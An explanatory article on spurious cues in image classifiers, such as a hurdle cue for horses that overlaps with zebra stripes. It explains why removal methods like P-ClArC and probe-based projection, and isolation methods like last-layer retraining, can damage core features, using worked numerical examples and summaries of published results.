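# Spurious cues that look like the true class, and why removing or isolating features fails on them

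## Spurious cues and the two ways of taking them out

A spurious cue is a visual pattern that predicts a label in an image classifier's training images but is not part of what the label means. In ImageNet, a standard set of photographs labelled in 1,000 classes, most pictures of a tench show an angler holding the fish, and most pictures of butterflies also show flowers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite both examples in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, and also describe networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific metal tokens. A classifier that relies on such a cue does well when the cue and the class appear together and badly when they don't.

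Researchers have two broad remedies for a network that relies on a spurious cue. Feature removal deletes or suppresses the part of the network's internal representation that encodes the cue. Feature isolation tries to make the classifier use only the features that belong to the class. Both work only if the network represents the cue and the class separately. Often it doesn't, and one reason is that the cue looks like the class, with the same stripes, pale patches or lettering. Removing the cue then also removes some of what the network uses to recognise the class.

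### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers are neural networks, which process an image through a series of simple arithmetic steps called layers, using numerical settings (weights) learned in training. The first layer receives the image as a grid of pixel values, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, for the next layer. Early layers mostly respond to simple things such as edges and colours, and later layers to more complex things such as a sticking plaster on a patient's skin. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

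We can split the network at one layer. The layers up to and including that one form the feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of m activations, a(x), and the remaining layers form the model head, which turns those activations into class scores. We can then treat a(x) as a point in m-dimensional space and a feature as a direction in that space, so that images with stripes lie further along the "stripes" direction than images without them. Treating features as directions is a common working assumption, but it has not been established for every network.

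Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error over the training images. That average doesn't distinguish legitimate patterns from spurious cues, so when the two occur together, the network tends to favour whichever is easier to learn, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They trained a linear classifier on points in a plane whose two classes differed only in height, and it drew a horizontal boundary between them. Then they shifted some points of one class sideways, as a cue would, and trained again. The new boundary still put every training point on the correct side, but it was tilted, so the classification now depended partly on sideways position, which had nothing to do with the class.

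### Core features, clean images and what to measure

A core feature is a visual pattern that belongs to the class itself, such as a zebra's stripes. Whether a pattern is core or spurious depends on the class. Flowers, for example, are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), the source of that example, identified 630 spurious features across all of ImageNet and found that 63.8% of them were also core for some other class. Deleting a cue from the whole network will therefore often delete something that another class needs, whether or not the cue resembles the true class.

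Average accuracy hides reliance on a cue, because most test images contain the usual combination of cue and class. The Waterbirds benchmark consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, which gives four groups. The two matching combinations have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, while the mismatched ones have only 184 and 56. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same type of network on several versions of the data. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, was 91.9% when bird and background were unrelated, 73.8% when they matched in 95% of images, and 38.4% when they always matched.

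Researchers also need to measure a correction's effect on clean images, meaning images without the cue, because a network that ignores its input altogether is also insensitive to the cue. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, call the harm that a correction does to legitimate features "collateral damage". Researchers usually measure it as lost accuracy on clean images.

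### Removal: finding the cue's direction and projecting it out

To remove a cue one first has to find it among the activations. The usual tool is the concept activation vector, or CAV, a direction that points from images without a concept to images with it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, as a way to measure how much, say, a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. Their recipe:

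- Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
- Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
- Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
- Take the vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the striped side.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found a weakness in this recipe. The linear classifier's job is to separate the two sets, so its weights also respond to noise and to unrelated features wherever that improves the separation, and the resulting vector can swing well away from the concept's true direction. They propose a "pattern" CAV instead. When the labels are a plain yes or no, it comes down to subtracting one average from another:

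v ∝ (mean activation with the cue) − (mean activation without the cue)

The choice matters in practice. Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to computer-generated pictures of birds and recorded how the activations moved. They compared each CAV with this movement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In one network, the pattern CAV had a similarity of 0.824, and the CAV from classifier weights had 0.101. But a difference of averages includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, so v can also include whatever tends to accompany the cue in the example images.

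Given v, the removal method P-ClArC (short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation), which Anders and colleagues devised, inserts one step between the feature extractor and the head. It replaces the activations a of every image with

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z⁻)

where v is the cue's CAV, scaled to length one, and z⁻ is the mean activation of cue-free images. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The bracket a − z⁻ is the difference between this image and the average cue-free image. Multiplying by vᵀ reduces that difference to a single number, the amount of it that lies along the cue's direction. Multiplying by v turns the number back into a vector, and the subtraction takes that vector away. Every image ends up at the same position along v, namely that of the average cue-free image, and keeps its position in all directions at right angles to v.

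With two activations, v = (1, 0) and z⁻ = (2, 5), an image at (9, 4) moves to (2, 4). An image at (1, 7), which may never have contained the cue, moves to (2, 7).

P-ClArC needs no retraining, which is much of its appeal. If the head is a single linear layer, the projection is equivalent to deleting the part of the head's weights along v and adding a constant. For several cues, the projection removes the whole subspace that their CAVs span.

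The method rests on two assumptions:

- Adding the cue to an image moves its activations along v.
- Every other concept lies at right angles to v.

If the second assumption holds, cue-free images all have about the same position along v, and the correction barely changes them. Anders and colleagues call this assumption "strong", and earlier work by Kim and colleagues had already given reason to doubt it. They found that the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often "far from orthogonal", and suggested that the representations of dotted, striped and meshed textures might overlap.

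If a core feature's direction is not orthogonal to the cue direction v, P-ClArC removes part of that feature too. Suppose the core feature has direction u, also of length one, and its cosine similarity with v is 0.6. A clean image with that feature at strength s is represented as z⁻ + s·u. P-ClArC subtracts 0.6s·v from it, which leaves s(1 − 0.6²), or 0.64s, along u. The image has lost more than a third of the core feature, even though it never contained the cue. At a similarity of 0.9, about a fifth of the feature is left.

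This overlap is called entanglement, which means that the internal representations of two concepts share enough that changing one changes the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the same rule for language models: two features can change independently only if their directions are at right angles. It uses an old example from word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". *Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists entanglement as one of three properties that affect CAVs in general, along with inconsistency between layers and dependence on where in the image the concept appears.

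### Isolation: keeping only what belongs to the class

Isolation methods are based on the more hopeful observation that a network misled by a spurious cue can still learn to recognise the true class. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a Waterbirds network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the same kind of birds against plain grey, and it reached 93.7%. Another network, which was trained without any mismatched birds and had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, reached 94%. So both networks had learned to recognise the birds well, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

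To reduce reliance on spurious cues, Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the feature extractor but replaces the last layer with one fitted on a small set of images in which all the groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in this set, so the new layer should give it little weight. Somebody has to assemble the balanced set, a requirement that *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) spells out. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) describe the procedure as isolating robust features but add that a network sometimes discards key attributes before the last layer, so they select features from all the layers.

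Other methods split the representation during training. Ye and colleagues describe one design that uses one encoder for the cue and one for the intrinsic features of the class, and swaps vectors between images to create unusual combinations. Another design confines the cue to a small part of the representation.

One can also inspect the network's individual units. For each ImageNet class, Wang and colleagues picked the five units that contributed most to the class score. They showed people the images that activated each unit most strongly, with heatmaps of the responsible regions, and asked them to mark the unit as core or spurious for that class. They then used the spurious units to find the training images with the least of the spurious cue, and retuned the last layer on those.

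None of these methods assumes that the cue and the core features are represented at right angles to each other. But last-layer retraining does need some weighting of the activations that follows the class and ignores the cue. Waterbirds is close to a best case for this. Its backgrounds and birds don't look much alike, and Kirichenko and colleagues report that the class scores for a picture are close to the sum of the scores for its background alone and its bird alone. If a single unit responds to both the cue and a core feature, changing its weight strengthens or weakens the effect of both together, and other units can compensate only if they carry the difference between the two.

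### Four relations between a cue and a class

A correction can lower accuracy on clean images even when the cue does not look like the class.

A cue and another feature may get similar CAVs merely because they often occur together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* for features such as beards and neckties, which both appear mainly on men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In a controlled test, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the rest, then put a white box in half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the others. P-ClArC with the ordinary timestamp CAV improved accuracy slightly on stamped images and lowered it significantly on clean ones. The clean images contained neither stamp nor box, so the loss must come from overlap with features of the faces, quite possibly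 the blond hair that the timestamp went with. This looks just like the damage caused by resemblance, although a timestamp does not resemble a face. When they recomputed the CAVs with a penalty for departing from right angles to one another, the corrected network did well on both stamped and clean images.

The cue may also cover part of the object. The green box that Bareeva and colleagues added hides much of the bird's beak, so the pictures with and without the box also differ in how much of the beak is visible. They average over large sets of pairs, which they expect to reduce this effect, but averaging doesn't help with an individual image. Anders and colleagues point out that an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath, and no later correction can recover them.

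A spurious cue can resemble a core feature by sharing visual properties such as texture, colour or shape. This is probably harder to undo than a cue and a feature often appearing together. More photographs of bearded men without neckties would give a network some reason to distinguish beards from neckties. But if a cue and a core feature are both striped, they are striped in every photograph, and the network has to find some other difference.

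Sometimes the cue looks like a real feature of the class it predicts, as a watermark on photographs of cartons looks like the lettering on the cartons themselves. Suppressing the lettering then weakens legitimate evidence for "carton", and the classifier gets worse at recognizing cartons. In other cases the cue looks like a different class, as a striped hurdle in pictures of horses looks like a zebra. Suppressing the stripes may then make the classifier worse at recognizing zebras but not horses, and anyone who tests it only on horses will miss the damage.

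## The hurdle, the horse and the zebra

Show-jumping photographs usually include both a horse and a hurdle, so a horse detector can learn to treat the hurdle as evidence of a horse. Bareeva and colleagues use this example to illustrate a risk of removing features. They write that suppressing the detector's "hurdle" direction also affects related directions such as "stripes", which may make the network worse at telling horses from zebras. The overlap is plausible because many hurdles have striped poles.

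This is only an illustration. Apparently no one has published an experiment that removes a hurdle feature from a network and then tests the network on zebras. Bareeva and colleagues ran their experiments on computer-generated birds and photographs of skin lesions.

The closest example in Bareeva and colleagues' appendix is a toy dataset of three-dimensional points in two classes. Clean points of class 1 lie around (0, 8, 0) and points of class 2 around (6, 1, 1). Two other groups in class 1 carry an artifact and lie around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). The researchers trained a small network on the points and applied P-ClArC directly to the coordinates. Many class 2 points then crossed the decision boundary, although none of them carried an artifact. The artifact group at (1, 1, 8) does share a low second coordinate with class 2, much as a hurdle shares stripes with a zebra. But the projection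 removed two of the three directions, leaving only one to separate the classes. A real layer has hundreds of directions, so the toy dataset probably exaggerates the damage.

### Where the hurdle comes from

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small grey-scale patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on Pascal photographs. They were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the deep network.

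To see what each classifier relied on, they traced its "horse" score back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap of the regions that contributed to the score. Then they grouped similar heatmaps automatically. For the Fisher vector model they found four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a copyright tag in upright pictures
- detecting the same kind of tag in wide pictures
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

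The evidence is strongest for the tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model predicted "horse". For the hurdle, their evidence is heatmaps and a comparison of pictures with and without hurdles.

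Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses when a hurdle was present, which nearly misled the researchers into thinking the deep network depended on the hurdle too. But the horse also looks different in these pictures. Photographers tend to catch a jumping horse from the front, in mid-air, so it fills a tall, narrow part of the picture. In the heatmaps for these pictures, the Fisher vector model's score came from the hurdle, while the deep network's came from the horse and the rider's knees, with no visible contribution from the hurdle.

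The example combines parts of two different models. The Fisher vector model relied on hurdles but never had to tell a horse from a zebra, because Pascal VOC has no zebra class. The deep network had seen zebras, because ImageNet has separate classes for "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse), but it didn't rely on hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the deep network's larger and more varied earlier training. They tested one network on one collection of photographs, so other deep networks might still use hurdles, but the 2019 work isn't evidence that they do.

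### Stripes as evidence for a zebra

The other half of the example, that networks need stripes to recognise zebras, has better support. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) measured how much several concepts contributed to the "zebra" score of networks trained on ImageNet. They computed a CAV for each concept, then estimated how much movement along it contributed to the change in predicted probability between a blank white image and the photograph. Across 100 zebra photographs, "striped" and "horse" both contributed clearly, while "dotted" and "zigzagged" contributed no more than CAVs fitted to shuffled labels. Results were consistent across four network designs. In three hand-picked photographs, "striped" contributed more when the zebra was close to the camera, and "horse" contributed more when it was far away.

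*Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021) reports a network with an even simpler rule. It assigned any horse-like animal with stripes to the zebra class, whatever its colour. It therefore classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct brownish relative of the zebra, as a zebra. That prediction changed only after further training with an explicit rule that zebras are black and white. By contrast, the network that Schrouff and colleagues tested did not predict "zebra" for a picture of a cross between a donkey and a zebra.

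A correction that weakens the stripes in a zebra photograph will therefore probably lower the zebra score. The argument also depends on how far a trained network's "hurdle" direction overlaps with its "stripes" direction, which remains unmeasured. The experiment would not be hard to run. It needs a network trained on both animal classes, with enough jumping horses in the training data to make it rely on hurdles, and a test on ordinary zebra photographs before and after the correction.

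### Two problems in one example

Bareeva and colleagues use the horse and the zebra to make two separate points, and it helps to keep them apart.

A feature can be spurious for one class and valid for another, as flowers are spurious for butterflies but valid for daisies. If a network has learned to use stripes as evidence for a horse, deleting them from every image also deletes the zebra's stripes, even if the stripe direction overlaps with nothing else. A more accurate CAV would not help, because the CAV is already right and the mistake is applying the correction to every class.

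The other problem is entanglement. The cue here is the hurdle, which is not a core feature of either animal, so deleting only the hurdle everywhere would be fine. But the network's hurdle direction overlaps with its stripes direction, so deleting the hurdle also harms zebra classification.

If stripes are valid for zebras and spurious for horses, limiting the correction to horses is enough. But if the representations overlap, the correction can also damage an image that contains a hurdle.

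### The projection in numbers

The following example is constructed, and its numbers come from no real network. Let an image have three activations:

(stripes, horse shape, features that only hurdles have)

If the three coordinates are stripes, horse shape and hurdle-only features, a plain horse is (0, 1, 0) and a zebra is (1, 1, 0). A hurdle adds 0.6 to the stripes and 0.8 to the hurdle-only features, so a horse at a hurdle is (0.6, 1, 0.8). The classifier labels a horse-shaped animal a zebra if its stripes value exceeds 0.7, and a horse otherwise.

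The hurdle's direction is the average horse at a hurdle minus the average plain horse, which gives v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), already of length one. Both sets of pictures show horses because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, the examples for a CAV usually need to come from a single class. If the pictures without hurdles showed cars and dogs, the difference would also contain horse shape, and removing that direction would damage the recognition of horses. In this example v contains only what the hurdle adds, so its overlap with stripes is not an estimation error.

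P-ClArC with z⁻ = 0 subtracts (vᵀa)v from a. The horse at a hurdle has vᵀa = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so it becomes (0, 1, 0), a plain horse, as intended. The plain horse has vᵀa = 0 and doesn't change. The zebra has vᵀa = 0.6, so the method subtracts 0.6v = (0.36, 0, 0.48) and the zebra becomes (0.64, 1, −0.48). Its stripe value is now below 0.7, so the classifier labels it a horse.

The zebra, which had no hurdle in its picture, also ends up with a negative amount of hurdle. The simple rule above doesn't use that third number, but a real model head might, and it may never have been trained on such a value.

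In general, after P-ClArC, a clean image keeps 1 − c² of a feature's strength, measured from z⁻, where c is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and v. The remaining vector also points in a slightly different direction, and its total length is √(1 − c²) of the original.

| Cosine similarity c | Strength left along the feature's own direction | Total length left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
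| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The total length matters if someone retrains the head. A new head could align with the remainder and get a zebra signal of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the old head. P-ClArC keeps the old head, so it doesn't get this benefit.

A small overlap causes little loss, because the loss grows with the square of c. With the threshold at 0.7, a zebra with stripes of strength 1 is still classified as a zebra until c reaches about 0.55. A zebra with stripes of strength 0.8 is misclassified once c reaches about 0.35. If distant zebras have weaker stripes in the representation, as the hand-picked photographs of Schrouff and colleagues suggest, they would be the first to be misclassified as horses.

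The outcome also depends on the reference point z⁻, which determines which class is misclassified first. If v stays the same but the cue-free images are half horses and half zebras, then z⁻ = (0.5, 1, 0). The zebra moves to (0.82, 1, −0.24), and its stripes stay above the threshold. Horses with and without a hurdle both move to (0.18, 1, 0.24). All three predictions are now right, but the difference in stripes between horse and zebra still shrinks from 1 to 0.64, as before, because the shrinkage depends on the overlap between v and the stripe direction.

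### Damage or residue

Turning v away from stripes leaves the hurdle's stripes in place. If we instead remove the direction (0, 0, 1), which contains only the hurdle's own features, the zebra stays at (1, 1, 0), but the horse at a hurdle becomes (0.6, 1, 0). Any part of the head that used the hurdle's stripes as evidence for a horse can still do so.

| Image | Before | After removing (0.6, 0, 0.8) | After removing (0, 0, 1) |
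|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Horse at a hurdle | (0.6, 1, 0.8) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 1, 0) |
| Zebra | (1, 1, 0) | (0.64, 1, −0.48) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Zebra at a hurdle | (1.6, 1, 0.8) | (0.64, 1, −0.48) | (1.6, 1, 0) |

One can also remove a direction in between, such as (0.3, 0, 0.95). This leaves the zebra with 0.91 of its stripes and the horse with about 0.32 of stripes from the hurdle. It is a good compromise in this example because it avoids three quarters of the damage and still removes about half of the residue, but no single direction reduces both the damage and the residue to zero.

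The table has one column for the pattern CAV and one for the CAV taken from a classifier's weights, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the filter. The filter tilts away from whatever the unwanted concept shares with the intended one, because an accurate detector has to cancel that interference. In the constructed example, if the training pictures include zebras, the best linear detector of hurdles ignores stripes and uses only the third number, so its direction is (0, 0, 1), while the pattern is (0.6, 0, 0.8).

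Projecting out the pattern leaves no linearly readable information about the concept. Projecting out the filter disables one linear detector, but another can still recover the concept from what remains. The usual advice to prefer pattern CAVs is therefore sound for removing the cue, but when the cue looks like a core feature, removing it this way also damages the core feature.

This also limits the penalty that Erogullari and colleagues used to push CAVs towards right angles. It worked well for their timestamp, which doesn't depend on hair colour, but stripes are part of what defines a striped hurdle. Forcing the hurdle's CAV to a right angle with "stripes" gives (0, 0, 1), which leaves a residue.

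### Correcting only some of the images

R-ClArC, the remedy that Bareeva and colleagues propose, keeps the projection but applies it only when there is a reason to. For every image x, a condition produces a set r(x) of cues to remove:

- If r(x) contains at least one cue, the method projects out those cues and no others.
- If r(x) is empty, the activations stay as they are.

Bareeva and colleagues test two conditions, separately and together. Under the class condition, the method removes a cue only if the network's uncorrected prediction is on a list of classes known to go with that cue. Under the cue condition, a separate detector must first find the cue in the image. The network processes the image once as usual, and if the condition holds, the head runs again on the corrected activations. They also suggest finer conditions, such as checking that the cue actually contributed to the prediction,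 or asking an expert to judge from the heatmap.

Both conditions work for the ordinary zebra. The uncorrected prediction is "zebra", which isn't on the hurdle's list, and the picture contains no hurdle for the detector to find. Either condition therefore leaves the zebra's stripes intact, while the horse at a hurdle is still corrected. This solves the problem of a feature that is spurious for horses and valid for zebras, but it also hides the entanglement on every image the method doesn't correct. In the experiments, the conditions restored most of the accuracy that P-ClArC had lost on clean images, though not in every setting.

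With a hurdle beside it, the zebra is at (1.6, 1, 0.8). The cue condition holds because there is a hurdle. Since vᵀa = 1.6, the projection subtracts 1.6v, or (0.96, 0, 1.28), which leaves (0.64, 1, −0.48). P-ClArC produced the same point for the zebra without a hurdle, and the classifier again classifies it as a horse. The hurdle had added only 0.6 to the stripes, but the correction subtracted 0.96, so it also removed 0.36 of the zebra's own stripes.

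The class condition does better here, because the uncorrected prediction under the constructed rule is "zebra", so the projection isn't applied. But if a network weights hurdles strongly towards "horse", its uncorrected prediction may well be "horse", which is the mistake the correction should repair. The condition then holds, and the projection removes the hurdle together with over a third of the zebra's stripes.

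Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that, even on images with the cue, the projection "may still inadvertently alter valid concepts crucial for prediction". They add that suppressing a single direction doesn't always eliminate the cue's influence, and that a condition can fail to trigger when it should. How much the change to valid concepts matters depends on how often the cue appears with the class it resembles. Zebras seldom stand beside hurdles, so a network corrected in this way would rarely make the mistake. The problem would show up much more often with a cue that appears in pictures of every class.

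In the constructed example, the hurdle's contribution can be removed separately because the hurdle has features of its own. We can use the third number to measure how much hurdle the image contains, here 0.8/0.8 = 1, and then subtract that amount of v. The zebra beside the hurdle becomes (1, 1, 0), the horse at the hurdle becomes (0, 1, 0), and the zebra without a hurdle stays the same. P-ClArC can't do this because it uses one direction both to measure the cue and to subtract it. R-ClArC comes close to having a separate direction for measuring, since its cue detector is a linear classifier on the same layer, but it uses only the detector's yes-or-no output.

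This works less well the more the cue looks like the core feature. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the hurdle-only number causes an error of 0.075 in the corrected stripes. If the hurdle were mostly stripes, with v = (0.96, 0, 0.28), the same error would shift the corrected stripes by 0.34, enough to misclassify a zebra as a horse. If the hurdle had no features of its own, its stripes would be indistinguishable from the zebra's in these three activations.

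## What can be proved about removing a feature

Two theoretical results give general conditions under which removing a feature does harm. In both, the harm occurs in settings where the cue looks nothing like the class. A third line of work proves that a correction can completely hide a cue from linear classifiers, and examines how much information about the class remains.

### Exact removal can still raise the error

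Accuracy can drop after a feature is removed because the core features are too noisy to predict the label alone, or because the removal damaged them. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) ruled out both causes by construction and found that the error can still increase.

The setting is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Each example has a list z of d core features. The target is y = θ*·z and the spurious feature is s = β*·z, both without noise. The core features fully determine the target, so s adds no information about it, and removing s does not change z.

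Khani and Liang compare a full model, which uses z and s, with a core model, which uses only z. There are fewer training examples than features, so many weightings fit the training data perfectly. For each model, they use the weighting with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier work had shown that ordinary gradient training tends towards such solutions.

Their smallest example has two core features and one training example:

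- The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂.
- The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, for some number α.
- The training example is z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2.

The core model learns the weights (2, 0), whose squares sum to 4. The full model can fit equally well by putting weight 1 on each of z₁ and s, and those squares sum to only 2. Its prediction is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The training example contains no information about z₂, so it doesn't determine the weight on z₂. The core model effectively uses a weight of 0 and the full model uses α, while the true weight is 2. Removing s therefore raises the error whenever α lies between 0 and 4. For example, removal introduces error at α = 2, where the full model is exactly right, but reduces error at α = −1.

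The same thing happens with any number of features. Call a direction seen if the training examples vary along it, and unseen if they don't. Both models are exactly right in the seen directions. In the unseen ones the core model uses weight zero, and the full model uses w·β*, where w is the weight it gave to s. That weight is

w = θ*ᵀΠβ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*)

where Π projects onto the seen directions. So w depends on how far the target and the cue agree where there was training data. Whether this helps depends on how far they agree where there was none:

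error(full) − error(core) = w²B − 2wA

Here A = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ* measures the agreement between cue and target in the unseen directions, B is the same expression with θ* replaced by β*, and Σ describes how the test examples vary. It follows that removing s raises the error exactly when w and A have the same sign and |w| < 2|A|/B, which is Proposition 1. In the small example, w = 1. If z₂² averages 1 on the test data, then A = 2α and B = α², so removing s raises the error exactly when 0 < α < 4, as before.

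Since Σ differs between groups of images, the same removal can hurt one group and help another. With a third core feature, θ* = (2, 2, 2), β* = (1, 2, −2) and the single training example (1, 0, 0), the full model in effect uses the weights (2, 2, −2) and the core model (2, 0, 0). Removing s hurts test examples that vary mostly in the second feature and helps those that vary mostly in the third. (The paper's sentence about this example has the two groups the wrong way round, but its estimated weights give this result.)

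Khani and Liang prove that even when the cue and the target depend on entirely different features, so that β*ᵢθ*ᵢ = 0 for every i, one can construct a training set and two test sets such that removing the cue raises the error on one and lowers it on the other. Balancing the data so that cue and target are statistically independent doesn't guarantee that removal is safe either. The only exception is when β* is a multiple of θ*, in which case removal never lowers the error, but then the cue is a rescaled copy of the target and wouldn't be called spurious.

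These results don't justify keeping the cue, because the comparison assumes that s keeps its relation to the core features at test time. If s can change by itself, the full model's worst-case error is always larger than the core model's. Removing one of several cues can also increase the model's reliance on those that remain. In another small example with two cues, dropping one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

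Khani and Liang found the same trade-off in experiments. They trained small networks on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a celebrity wears lipstick, with "wears earrings" as the spurious feature.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
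| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but worst-group accuracy rose by almost 26. For someone who cares about the worst group, this removal was a success. It was also very limited, because it only took away an extra yes-or-no input for earrings. The core model still received the photograph, in which the earrings were visible.

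In a second experiment, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to name the left one. The right digit's label served as the cue and matched the left digit's label in 90% of cases. The two labels depend on separate halves of the image, yet removing the cue still lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. The gap shrank as the training set grew, which fits the theory, since more examples leave fewer unseen directions. Unlabelled photographs can also help recover the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang had the full model label 50,000 more CelebA photographs, then added these to the training data for a model without the earrings feature. Average accuracy recovered to 83.2%, while accuracy on the earrings-only group stayed at 58.7%.

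### One picture, two readings

By design, the theorem excludes the problem from the zebra example, in which the removal itself damages the core features. A Stanford AI Lab blog post that explains the theorem illustrates this older explanation with a photograph from a sport prediction task, where removing gender information also corrupted the weights and the bar in the image.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) includes the photograph as an example of success. The researchers trained a network to alter photographs so that a second network, the adversary, could no longer predict the person's gender, while the objects and actions stayed recognisable. They say the altered picture hides the person's gender but still shows enough to tell that she is lifting weights.

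Both readings can be right, since the weights may be damaged and still recognisable. One picture can't show how much the damage matters to a classifier. Averaged over the test images, the best versions of the method lower accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. The picture still illustrates what the theorem excludes. If the person and the barbell share parts of the image, a method that removes one will probably affect the other.

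The same work also includes an experiment related to the theorem about balanced data. Wang and colleagues balanced a set of activity photographs so that men and women appeared equally often with every activity. A classifier that saw only the activity labels guessed the person's gender correctly 54% of the time, close to chance. A classifier that saw the outputs of a network trained on the balanced photographs guessed correctly 75% of the time. They suspect that unlabelled features explain the difference. If children often appear in cooking pictures, and also appear more often with women, a network can pick up gender through the children even when "cooking" itself is balanced.

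### Why a probe picks up the wrong feature

Researchers also call the linear classifier behind a CAV a probe. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) fits a linear probe for the concept, projects out the direction of the probe's weights, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no probe can detect the concept. One round is the same as projecting out the "filter" CAV.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that removing a feature with a probe can go wrong even under very favourable conditions. They assume that the task features and the concept features occupy separate coordinates, and that the concept features alone identify the concept perfectly. A probe therefore doesn't need the task features. But training with the usual losses tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the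 nearest example. If the task features also separate the nearest examples correctly, giving them some weight widens the margin, so the trained probe will use them.

In a constructed example, four photographs each have two activations, (horse, hurdle), each measured relative to its average. The first two photographs lie nearest to the boundary between hurdle and no hurdle.

| Photograph | Before | After one projection | After two |
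|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, faint hurdle | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| No horse, no hurdle but something like one | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| No horse, obvious hurdle | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Horse, clearly no hurdle | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

A probe that uses only the second number separates hurdle from no hurdle with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally has a margin of √2, or about 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out its direction turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). Two of the photographs become (0, 0), but the hurdle is still detectable in the other two. The "horse" number also now depends on the hurdle. A new photograph at (1, 3), a horse at an obvious hurdle, moves to (−1, 1), so a classifier that uses the first number no longer detects a horse. A second round of projection removes the remaining information about the hurdle, but it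 also reduces every photograph to (0, 0).

Kumar and colleagues prove in general that the first projection mixes or damages the task features in a way that no later projection can undo. They also prove that every further round shrinks the representation, as long as the new probe finds a new direction, so enough rounds can reduce it to nothing.

Experiments on text tested this. Each started with a classifier trained not to use the concept at all, so a correct removal should change nothing.

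- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is the presence of negation words such as "nobody".
- In Twitter-PAN16, the task is to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept is the author's gender.
- In Twitter-AAE, the task is to judge a tweet's sentiment, and the concept is the author's race.
- In a synthetic dataset, the task is to find number words, and the concept is sentence length.

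The experiments also varied how often the task label and the concept agreed in the data given to INLP, from 50% (no correlation) to 99%. On MultiNLI, the classifier ended at chance accuracy in every setting except 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy ended below 60% in the correlated settings. On the synthetic data, accuracy fell to 50% in every setting, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

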